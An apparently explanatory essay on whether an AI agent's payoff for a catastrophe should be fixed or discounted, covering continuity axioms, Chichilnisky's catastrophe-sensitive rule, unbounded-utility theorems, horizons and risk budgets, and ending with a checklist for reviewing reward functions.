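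Jensen, whose 2012 work Stefánsson builds on, proved a stronger result than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz but doubted that there was a real puzzle. Jensen argued that Temkin relies on two incompatible ideas of how value adds up, and that under either idea one of the conflicting principles loses its appeal. If we can only rank outcomes, we can't say that the steps between neighbours are small, so we have little reason to expect a trade-off at every step. If the steps have sizes that we can add, a disaster amounts to many small losses, so we should expect a small enough chance of it to be acceptable.

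Stefánsson derives the conflict without using substitution. He assumes that if the bad outcome in a lottery becomes slightly worse, a lower chance of it can compensate. For example, an agent might value lotteries over ten equally spaced outcomes, numbered from 1 (the worst) to 10, by their averages. Outcome 9 is then as good as a lottery between 10 and 8 with a 1/2 chance of 8. If we replace 8 with 7, the chance has to fall to 1/3, then to 1/4 for outcome 6, and so on to 1/9 for outcome 1. The chance stays positive, so by transitivity the agent accepts some risk of the worst outcome for a one-step gain. Stefánsson derives the full axiom by adding a similar assumption about improving the good outcome.

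The argument depends on a series of small steps down to the disaster. With the fixed penalty, the running example has no such series, because no history is worth between −900 and 0. With the discounted penalty, a disaster at step 0 is worth −999, and each step of delay raises the value by at most 11, until the value passes 0 at step 239. An agent that accepts trade-offs between neighbouring dates must then accept some chance of an immediate disaster. A payoff that is continuous in histories can therefore make the axiom harder to reject, even though the two kinds of continuity are logically independent.

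Stefánsson also describes a compromise. The small trade-offs stop at the threshold for catastrophe, and the agent risks a catastrophe only for a large enough improvement. In his example with ten outcomes, only outcome 1 is catastrophic and an improvement must be at least seven places. The agent would accept some chance of catastrophe to move from outcome 2 to outcome 9, but none to move from 2 to 8. This is consistent, but both the threshold and the minimum improvement need a justification. Stefánsson finds it too extreme to refuse every chance of catastrophe no matter how large the possible improvement.

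### Chichilnisky's extra term

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky wants a rule that sometimes accepts a small chance of catastrophe and sometimes refuses every chance. She argues against a related axiom, *monotone continuity*. The axiom concerns a series of events, each contained in the one before, with no state of the world common to all of them. An example is "the disaster strikes at step n or later" as n grows. If one option is better than another, the axiom requires that changing their outcomes on a late enough event in the series doesn't reverse the ranking. Chichilnisky (2010), in *The Foundations of Probability with Black Swans*, repeats an example from Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who developed the axiom. In this example, the axiom implies that one cent with a small enough chance of death is better than nothing, which Arrow admitted "may sound outrageous at first blush".

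*An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (Chichilnisky, 2000) proves that expected utility is "insensitive to small-probability events" if utilities are bounded. Suppose one option's expected utility is δ higher than another's, and all utilities lie between −K and K. If we change both options only on an event with probability below δ/(6K), each expected utility changes by less than δ/3, so the ranking stays the same. In the running example, the expected utility of stopping after 230 steps is 66.7 higher than that of stopping at once. With K = 1,000, no change on an event with probability below 1.1% can reverse that ranking.

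The threshold depends on which options we compare, so "insensitive" is a misleading word for this. The hazard of 1 in 10,000 is far below 1.1%, but it determines when the agent should stop. Expected utility can give great weight to a rare disaster, but an agent who maximizes it can't refuse every chance of one, however small.

Chichilnisky proposes three axioms instead:

- The value of an option depends linearly and continuously on its utilities in the different states of the world.
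- The ranking is sensitive to rare events.
- The ranking is sensitive to frequent events.

For the continuity requirement, Chichilnisky measures the distance between two options by the largest difference between their utilities in any state, apart from states with zero probability in total. Two policies that differ only in a 1 in a billion chance of losing 1,000 are therefore 1,000 apart. She calls this notion of closeness the "topology of fear". She then proves that every ranking that satisfies the axioms has the form

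> λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (extra term), with λ strictly between 0 and 1.

The extra term gives no weight to any bounded set of states, so it depends only on the utilities of states arbitrarily far out. For example, if the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the term can be the limit of the utilities as the state number grows.

Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, apply the rule to someone who values their life at $3 million and can earn $220,000 by swallowing a pill that kills with probability p. They direct the extra term at death. We can rearrange their formula to show that the person should accept when

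> 220,000 > (1 − λ) × 3,000,000 + λ × p × 3,000,000.

The last term is the usual expected loss, multiplied by λ. The term before it is a charge for accepting any chance of death, and it doesn't shrink with p. If λ is 0.9, the charge is $300,000, so the person refuses the pill however small p is. If offered $400,000 instead, they would accept a small enough p. Blasco and Chichilnisky also show that ordinary risk aversion can't make someone refuse at every p. Even with one very cautious utility function, the person accepts when p is 1 in 10 trillion.

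Everyday risks are a serious problem for this rule. With λ at 0.9, the same person wouldn't cross a street for less than $300,000. To cross for $5, they would need a λ above 0.999998, which reduces the flat charge to less than $5. But with a λ that high, they would also take the pill for $220,000 if p were 1 in a billion. If the extra term responds to death in the same way in both cases, no single λ explains both crossing streets and refusing the pill.

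The axioms also don't require the extra term to focus on the worst outcomes. In the running example, we could number the states by when the disaster would strike an agent that was still proceeding. An agent that stops after n steps is safe in every state from n on, so the limit of its utilities is just its earnings from n safe steps, and the extra term ignores early disasters. With λ at 1/2, the best plan is to stop after 300 steps instead of 230, so the extra term makes the agent take more risk. To prevent this, the designer has to choose a term that focuses on the disaster.

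One of Chichilnisky's examples may not need the extra term. An electricity company wants to maximise the expected amount of power it delivers and minimise the probability of a blackout. If it gives each aim a finite weight and adds them up, the result is ordinary expected utility with a fixed penalty for a blackout.

With finitely many states, the extra term has no infinite tail to put its weight on. Any additional weight must go to particular states, which amounts to using expected utility with different probabilities. For this case, *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) suggests something like a mixture of expected utility and *maximin*, which ranks options by their worst outcome. This mixture keeps the fixed penalty, but it isn't linear, so it violates the first axiom.

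Even with infinitely many states, the extra term is hard to use. It can be calculated as a limit only for options whose utilities converge. Chichilnisky acknowledges that extending the term to all options requires the Axiom of Choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain selections exist but gives no rule for making them, so a programmer has no general formula to implement.

### What people choose

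*The influence of fear in decisions* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2009) tested whether people depart from expected utility when an outcome is frightening. The experiment asked 50 students to imagine being kidnapped and locked in a room. They first compared lotteries over different periods of detention, which showed how much worse each student found a longer stay. They then chose probabilities for similar lotteries. Chanel and Chichilnisky excluded eight students whose answers were inconsistent.

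They then introduced a detention of 40 years. Each student had to name the chance of 40 years, with 3 months otherwise, that would be as bad as a certain detention of moderate length, between 4.5 and 18 months depending on the student's earlier answers. If the certain detention was 9 months, for example, and each extra month was equally bad, the predicted chance was 6/477, or about 1.3%. The 42 remaining students answered as follows:

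| Answer compared with the prediction | Students |
|---|---|
| zero | 10 |
| above zero, but less than a fifth of it | 9 |
| within a factor of five | 17 |
| more than five times as high | 6 |

Chanel and Chichilnisky judged that three of the six high answers could fit the standard theory, so they counted 22 students whose answers didn't fit it and 20 whose answers did. They argue that existing theories in which emotion distorts probabilities could explain the nine low answers, but not the ten zeros.

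The zeros are weak evidence that no chance would be acceptable. The students answered a single hypothetical question about 40 years of detention, and some may have written zero to mean a negligible chance. Fear may also have confused them. One student reported being "completely terrified" and choosing 100% and then 0% before becoming unsure. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010) that strong emotions make people neglect probabilities and overreact to risks. If that explains the zeros, they are mistakes, and a designer shouldn't copy them into an agent's payoff.

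Chanel and Chichilnisky's 2011 paper reports a separate experiment at an economics research centre. They offered people a hypothetical €152,450 to swallow one of a billion pills, exactly one of which was deadly. In 1998, 33 of 64 people refused, and in 2009, 77 of 120 did. Under an expected-value calculation, each refusal implies that the person valued their life at more than €152 trillion. Of the 57 people who answered both times, 12 switched from yes to no and 3 from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had had children in between, which suggests that some of them were considering how their death would affect others. Some of those who refused said they might have accepted more money. The experiment doesn't test whether people who refused a 1 in a billion chance of death for that sum would also refuse every smaller chance.

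### Penalties without a limit

A penalty might grow without limit instead of staying fixed. Suppose the penalty for a disaster at step t is t, perhaps because more people are alive at later dates. With the constant hazard of 1 in 10,000, an agent that never stops has an expected penalty of 9,999. This is finite because very late disasters are rare enough to offset their size.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that this breaks down for an agent that considers every computable environment possible. Suppose that:

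- the agent gives each computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a lower limit for that probability;
- utility depends only on what the agent perceives;
- a program can find finite sequences of perceptions that guarantee a loss larger than any given number.

Then every policy's expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. If gains are unlimited in the same way as losses, it is always undefined.

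The proof uses the fact that short programs can describe enormous numbers. Suppose a program of k bits has a probability of about 2^−k. A program of 300 bits then has a probability of about 10^−90, but 300 bits are more than enough to describe a loss of 10^(10^100). The largest number that programs of up to k bits can produce grows faster than any computable function of k. So infinitely many environments have losses larger than the inverse of their probabilities. Each adds at least 1 to the expected loss, so the total can't be finite.

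The theorem doesn't apply to the running example with its fixed penalty. That payoff is discontinuous in histories, but it is bounded, so its expectation always exists. The theorem can apply to a continuous payoff if a step can bring infinitely many observations, because the payoff can then be unbounded. If each step allows only finitely many actions and observations, the space of histories is compact, so every continuous payoff is bounded and a payoff with unlimited penalties must be discontinuous.

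De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. The agent could also consider fewer environments, or care about something other than its perceptions. Some uncomputable utility functions also avoid the problem, such as one equal to the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions. This function would have no upper limit, but high values would require long programs, which are improbable.

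The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in the economics of climate change. His 2009 "dismal theorem" combines expected utility with a heavy-tailed probability distribution, in which the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. According to Chanel and Chichilnisky, the theorem leads to the unacceptable conclusion that we should spend all our current resources on preventing future catastrophes.

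For a simplified example, let the utility of consumption c be −1/c, with today's consumption equal to 1. Suppose consumption falls to e^−k with probability 1/k^10, for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and otherwise stays the same. The loss of utility is then about e^k:

| k | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−10 | 22,000 | 0.000002 |
| 50 | 10^−17 | 5 × 10^21 | 53,000 |
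| 100 | 10^−20 | 3 × 10^43 | 3 × 10^23 |

The contributions look negligible at k = 10, but they eventually grow without limit, so the expected loss is infinite.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the distribution has a heavy tail and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Antony Millner proposed a bounded utility function, and Weitzman later suggested cutting off the tail of the distribution or capping the loss. Chanel and Chichilnisky cite an objection from Buchholz and Schymura, who found that catastrophes dominate decisions when utility has no lower limit and play no role when it has one.

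The expected loss also depends on the size of the cap. In the example, if we cap the loss at its value for k = 20, about 500 million, everything from k = 20 on adds only about 0.0001 to the expected loss. If we cap it at its value for k = 50, everything from k = 50 on adds about 300,000. The cap has a similar role to the penalty in the running example. According to Chanel and Chichilnisky, Weitzman admits that such choices are subjective.

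## Deciding whether to make the payoff continuous

In the running example, the agent should stop after 230 steps if the penalty is fixed. Discounting the penalty makes the payoff continuous, but the agent should then never stop, even though the disaster will eventually happen with probability 1. Making a payoff continuous this way changes what the agent will do, so mathematical convenience can't be the only reason for doing so.

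### Two payoffs, opposite plans

The fixed penalty gives each step an expected loss of 0.1 (see the section on planning), so a step is worth taking while 0.99^t is above 0.1, or t < ln 0.1 / ln 0.99 ≈ 229.1. The agent should therefore take steps 0 to 229.

It reaches step t with probability 0.9999^t, so a plan to stop after N steps is worth the sum of 0.9999^t × (0.99^t − 0.1) over the steps from 0 to N − 1. This equals

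> (1 − 0.989901^N) / 0.010099 − 1,000 × (1 − 0.9999^N),

where 0.989901 is 0.99 × 0.9999. The first term is the expected earnings and the second is the expected penalty. For N = 230 they are 89.4 and 22.7, which gives a value of 66.7 and a 2.3% chance of disaster. As N grows without limit, the earnings approach 99 and the penalty approaches 1,000, so never stopping is worth about −901.

If the penalty is also discounted, the penalty for a disaster at step t is 1,000 × 0.99^t, and the step is worth 0.99^t × (1 − 0.1). That value is always positive, so the agent never stops. The plan is worth 0.9/0.010099 ≈ 89.1. The disaster comes after about 10,000 steps on average, when its discounted penalty is practically zero.

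The two payoffs disagree over a wide range of discount factors and hazards:

| Discount factor | Hazard | Fixed penalty: stop after | Chance of disaster | Value | Discounted penalty: value of never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 22 steps | 0.2% | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100,000 | 459 steps | 0.5% | 94.3 | 98.9 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 230 steps | 2.3% | 66.7 | 89.1 |
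| 0.99 | 3 in 10,000 | 120 steps | 3.5% | 33.7 | 68.0 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,302 steps | 21% | 631 | 818 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 steps | 90% | 4,050 | 4,500 |

If the hazard is above 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty at step 0 is larger than the earnings, and the agent stops immediately under both payoffs. A fixed penalty doesn't guarantee caution. In the last row, a very patient agent expects to earn almost 5,000, so it accepts a 90% chance of losing 1,000.

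The agent stops after 230 steps because its earnings are discounted but its penalty isn't. If neither were discounted, every step would be worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the agent would again never stop. Anyone defending the 230-step plan therefore has to explain why late earnings count for less but a late disaster doesn't. For example, the earnings might be money, while the disaster might kill people.

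A designer who can't decide between the two payoffs can compare how much each wrong choice would lose. If the discounted penalty is right, stopping after 230 steps is worth 80.5, 8.6 below the best. If the fixed penalty is right, never stopping falls 968 below the best.

### Four repairs

Discounting is one of four common ways to deal with the discontinuity:

| Repair | What it restores | What it costs | Sign of misuse |
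|---|---|---|---|
| Discount the penalty | continuity | late disasters count for very little | nobody can justify the discount factor except as an aid to training |
| Stop counting at a horizon | continuity | disasters after the horizon are free | dangerous actions cluster just after the horizon |
| Limit the chance of disaster over a fixed period | a continuous payoff, plus a separate limit | risks below the limit are free | the limit starts afresh each period |
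| Keep the fixed penalty and assume that later hazards shrink fast enough | reliable estimates of expected payoffs | the assumption may be false | the result depends on hazards that nobody has measured |

### Discounting the penalty

Discounting can make a late disaster matter very little. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent at step 0 would accept a certain disaster at step 1,000 in return for an immediate gain of 0.05, because the discounted penalty is only 0.043 and the lost earnings are worth even less. A designer who finds this trade unacceptable shouldn't discount the penalty at that rate.

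The penalty can have its own discount factor, d. The agent then proceeds while 0.99^t is greater than 0.1 × d^t:

| Discount factor for the penalty | Agent stops after |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | never |
| 0.995 | 458 steps |
| 0.999 | 255 steps |
| 0.99999 | 230 steps |

All four payoffs are continuous, but the last one gives the same plan as the fixed penalty. The drawback is a much longer horizon, because the penalty doesn't fall below 1 until about step 691,000. If the hazard is much smaller and the agent can't stop, the slow discount also reduces the expected penalty. With a hazard of 1 in 10 million, the expected penalty is 1,000 if it is fixed and 9.9 with d = 0.99999.

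A discount doesn't have to be exponential. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* considers an agent that gives more weight to universes with simpler descriptions. A late period in one universe is also the beginning of another, so the effective discount falls very slowly, whatever discount the designer chose. A commenter objected that such an agent would, for no obvious reason, care more about a distant date with a short description than about other dates equally far away.

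Designers often add a discount factor to a payoff for technical reasons. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on cars that learn to drive by trial and error. Nearly all the papers discounted future rewards to help the learning algorithm, but Knox and colleagues left the discount out when they judged the reward functions, because they consider it part of the solution, not the task. A designer can do the same by training with a discount and evaluating the finished policy without one.

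### Stopping the count at a horizon

Suppose the fixed penalty applies only to disasters before some step H. As with the planning cut-offs, the agent stops after 230 steps if H is 329 or more, but never stops if H is smaller. At step 230, its remaining expected earnings are worth 9.8, so it will accept up to a 0.98% chance of losing 1,000 to reach the point where disasters no longer count. It can take at most 98 steps within that limit.

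If a mission really ends at step H, the horizon causes no problem. Otherwise, an agent that can run a dangerous experiment at any time has a reason to wait until step H. Reviewers can test for this by moving the horizon and checking whether the dangerous actions move with it.

A moving horizon, such as one that always covers the next 50 steps, avoids a fixed date after which disasters no longer count. But the agent may not carry out its own plans. In the running example, it would plan at step 0 never to stop, because it ignores all risk after the first 50 steps. It would keep making this plan until step 298, then stop because the risk over the next 50 steps would outweigh its remaining earnings.

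*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) shows that a simple investment problem has the same difficulty. An agent that tried to avoid it by predicting its own later decisions would have to look ahead without limit, because each day's decision depends on a horizon one day later than the previous day's.

### Limiting the chance of disaster

A designer can also remove the penalty from the payoff and limit the chance of disaster directly. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) calls this limit a risk budget, which caps the probability of failure over the whole planning period. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) describes similar limits that engineers use for the operating life of a system.

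If the limit on the chance of disaster in the running example is 1% over the first 1,000 steps, the agent can take 100 steps and earn an expected 63.1. A limit of 2.28% would allow exactly 230 steps, the same number as the fixed penalty allows, but the two match only when the hazard is 1 in 10,000. If the hazard falls to 1 in 100,000, the chance of disaster in the first 1,000 steps is 0.995% even if the agent never stops. That is within the 1% limit, so the agent continues forever, and the disaster eventually happens with probability 1.

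A limit also gives an agent no reason to avoid risks that stay below it. An agent well below the limit would add half a percentage point to the chance of disaster for a tiny gain. Once it reached the limit, it would refuse any further risk, however large the gain. A penalty avoids both problems because any added risk counts against an action, but a large enough gain can outweigh it.

The period a limit covers matters as much as its percentage. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) separates limits on each stage from limits on the total. A limit of 1% for each period of 1,000 steps allows a 63% chance of disaster over 100,000 steps. A single overall limit can also allow too much risk if the agent replans partway through. After 100 steps without a disaster, the agent has used up its 1%, but a planner that applied the 1% afresh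 to the remaining steps would let it take another 100 steps.

To prevent this, *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* (2013) makes the remaining risk tolerance part of the agent's state. In the running example, the tolerance starts at 1% and falls to about 0.50% after 50 safe steps. The risks the agent has already taken used up the other half, even though it survived them.

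### Keeping the fixed penalty

With a fixed penalty, the designer may have to make an assumption about late hazards. If the hazards have a finite sum, the expected penalty still to come shrinks to zero (see the section on estimation). Suppose the hazard starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every 1,000 steps. An agent that can't stop then has an expected penalty of about 181, compared with 1,000 if the hazard stayed constant.

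But if the hazard halves every 10,000 steps, the expected penalty is about 865. The two assumptions give the same hazards for the first 1,000 steps, so we can't tell which is right from those steps, however much data we collect. A designer who relies on such an assumption should report how the result changes when the hazard falls more slowly.

The running example doesn't need this assumption. The agent can stop safely and its hazard is known, so the 230-step plan is easy to find and remains the best plan under either of these falling hazards. A fixed penalty needs repair only if the discontinuity causes a problem, for example if the agent can't stop safely or must learn a tiny hazard by trial and error.

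### Should a utility function be continuous?

Some people think that every reasonable utility function should be continuous, whatever the designer cares about. One argument is that a finite agent can't evaluate a discontinuous payoff. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes, and then criticises, the reasoning that an agent must be able to compute its utility function's scores if it treats the function as a black box and searches for outcomes that score highly.

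This is a good reason to give such a search algorithm a continuous payoff. But an agent can also choose between policies by their expected payoffs, and it can calculate the 66.7 for the 230-step plan without evaluating any endless history. The argument is about ease of computation and has no bearing on whether a late disaster is less bad than an early one.

The other main argument for continuity is that discontinuous payoffs let an agent put off a problem forever, as in the procrastination paradox. But upper semicontinuity is enough to prevent this, as the section on planning showed, and the fixed disaster penalty is upper semicontinuous. So the argument supports requiring upper semicontinuity, but not lower semicontinuity, which full continuity also requires.

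Full continuity can also lead an agent to neglect distant disasters. Suppose an agent's only chance to prevent an otherwise certain disaster at step 1,000 is to give up 1 unit of payoff at step 0. With the discounted penalty, the agent refuses because the disaster reduces its payoff by less than 0.05. It would accept if the penalty were fixed.

Economists have long debated what continuity implies for future generations. In *Future-blindness and the product topology*, Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026) study rankings of endless income streams, using a notion of closeness that corresponds to the distance between histories used here. They prove that every continuous ranking is "eventually blind". If stream x is better than stream y, x remains better when y is improved only from a late enough date onward, even if the improvements get larger the later they start.

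Andrade and colleagues quote the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson, who wrote in 1980 that assuming continuity "reflects a value judgement". They also explain that economists find continuity convenient because it guarantees that a best affordable option exists.

Some theories adopt continuity as an axiom. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019) does so, and notes that its version is stronger than the one Tjalling Koopmans used in his classic work on discounting.

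Continuity can conflict with treating generations equally. *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income* (2026) cites a famous result by Peter Diamond from 1965: no complete, continuous ranking can be both impartial between generations and sensitive to the interests of each one. With the distance used here, the proof is short:

1. Let e_n be the stream that gives one unit of welfare to generation n and nothing to anyone else.
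2. Impartiality makes e_1 exactly as good as e_n, for every n.
3. As n grows, e_n converges to the stream that gives nobody anything, so continuity makes e_1 no better than that stream.
4. Sensitivity to generation 1 makes e_1 better, which is a contradiction.

Diamond's theorem uses a different distance, the largest difference in any single period. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) describes a ranking that meets all three conditions under a finer notion of closeness, which counts fewer streams as close. But continuity under that notion doesn't give us the guarantees about finite prefixes that make continuity useful here.

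If we replace the unit of welfare with a disaster, we can choose either a fixed or a discounted penalty. The fixed penalty treats a disaster as equally bad for every generation but makes the payoff discontinuous, while the discounted penalty keeps the payoff continuous but treats later generations as less important. We can't settle the choice mathematically, but a designer who chooses continuity should be willing to defend the unequal treatment.

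Another objection is that the end of a wonderful civilisation would never be almost as good as its continuing forever, however many steps it had lasted. If the payoff is continuous, there must be some number of steps after which the end would be almost as good, for any meaning of "almost". That number can be as large as we like, so someone who denies that it exists may be imagining too small a number. They may also think that extinction is terrible whenever it happens, which is a reason to use a fixed penalty and seems to me the strongest argument against requiring continuity. That argument depends on what people value, however, and people who think the value of a very long future levels off can consistently accept that such a number exists.

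### Preferences over events

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues that an agent doesn't need a utility function on whole histories. In a framework based on Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's work, the agent assigns values directly to events, such as "no disaster in the first 1,000 steps". These values must be coherent, meaning that the value of an event is the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts.

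Suppose an agent gets −1,000 if the disaster ever happens and 0 otherwise, and the hazard starts at 1 in 10,000 per step and halves every 1,000 steps. At the start, the agent expects −181. If no disaster happens in the first 1,000 steps, it then expects −95. The chance of a disaster in those steps is 9.5%, and 0.905 × (−95) + 0.095 × (−1,000) is about −181, so the values are coherent. The agent can keep updating them without ever determining whether the disaster will happen. In Demski's example, an agent gets 10 for pressing a button at some point and −10 for never pressing it. The agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. That probability falls each time it waits, so it presses at once.

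A reviewer replies below the essay that the expected values may be uncomputable too, as with the random program from the section on finite histories, where the chance of an eventual disaster is Chaitin's constant. The reviewer asks how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the expectations the agent needs are computable. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions and would rather understand the simpler, computable ones first.

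The reply shows that Demski's approach doesn't always make the calculations possible. But it does in a useful class of cases. If a program can compute the hazards and an upper bound on the sum of all those after step n, and this bound shrinks to zero as n grows, then it can compute the chance of an eventual disaster as accurately as we like. A designer who keeps the fixed penalty makes the same kind of assumption. The reviewer's advice to prefer simple cases is sensible for research, but it doesn't show that a discontinuous preference is irrational.

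Demski also acknowledges a remaining problem with the essay's preferred version, which relies on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. If waiting brings a real benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will press it later. Defining utility on events allows discontinuous preferences, but it doesn't ensure that an agent will act on them well.

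### Reviewing someone else's payoff

Published payoffs often fail simple checks. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could do this, seven gave the crash a higher score. For the other two, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. Under the stricter one, driving would still score at least as well as staying parked if the driver crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found no standard that defines safety in a way designers of driving rewards could use.

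Missing information makes such errors harder to find. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. All eight research groups that explained their design process had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A designer who does this may lower the crash penalty just because a large one keeps an untrained car from moving. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty in the definition, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

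A reviewer can use this checklist:

1. **Get the full definition.** It should include the discount factors, the step length, what ends a history, and what the agent can earn or repair after a disaster.
2. **Move the disaster later.** Calculate the penalty at steps 100, 10,000 and 1 million. If it doesn't shrink to zero and the disaster always remains possible, the payoff is discontinuous.
3. **Ask for the reason behind each discount.** Find out how small a gain at step 0 would make a certain disaster at step 1,000 acceptable.
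4. **Calculate the acceptable risk.** Find the chance of disaster at which acting and doing nothing are equally good, and compare it with the risk that the people affected would accept.
5. **Calculate the chance of disaster under the best policy,** both over the system's expected lifetime and without a time limit.
6. **Change every cut-off,** including the length of the simulation and the period of any risk limit. The plan should not depend on an arbitrary date.
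7. **Change the late hazards.** If the result depends on them, ask what evidence supports the assumption.
8. **Look for a safe way to stop,** and check that the agent can recognise when to use it.
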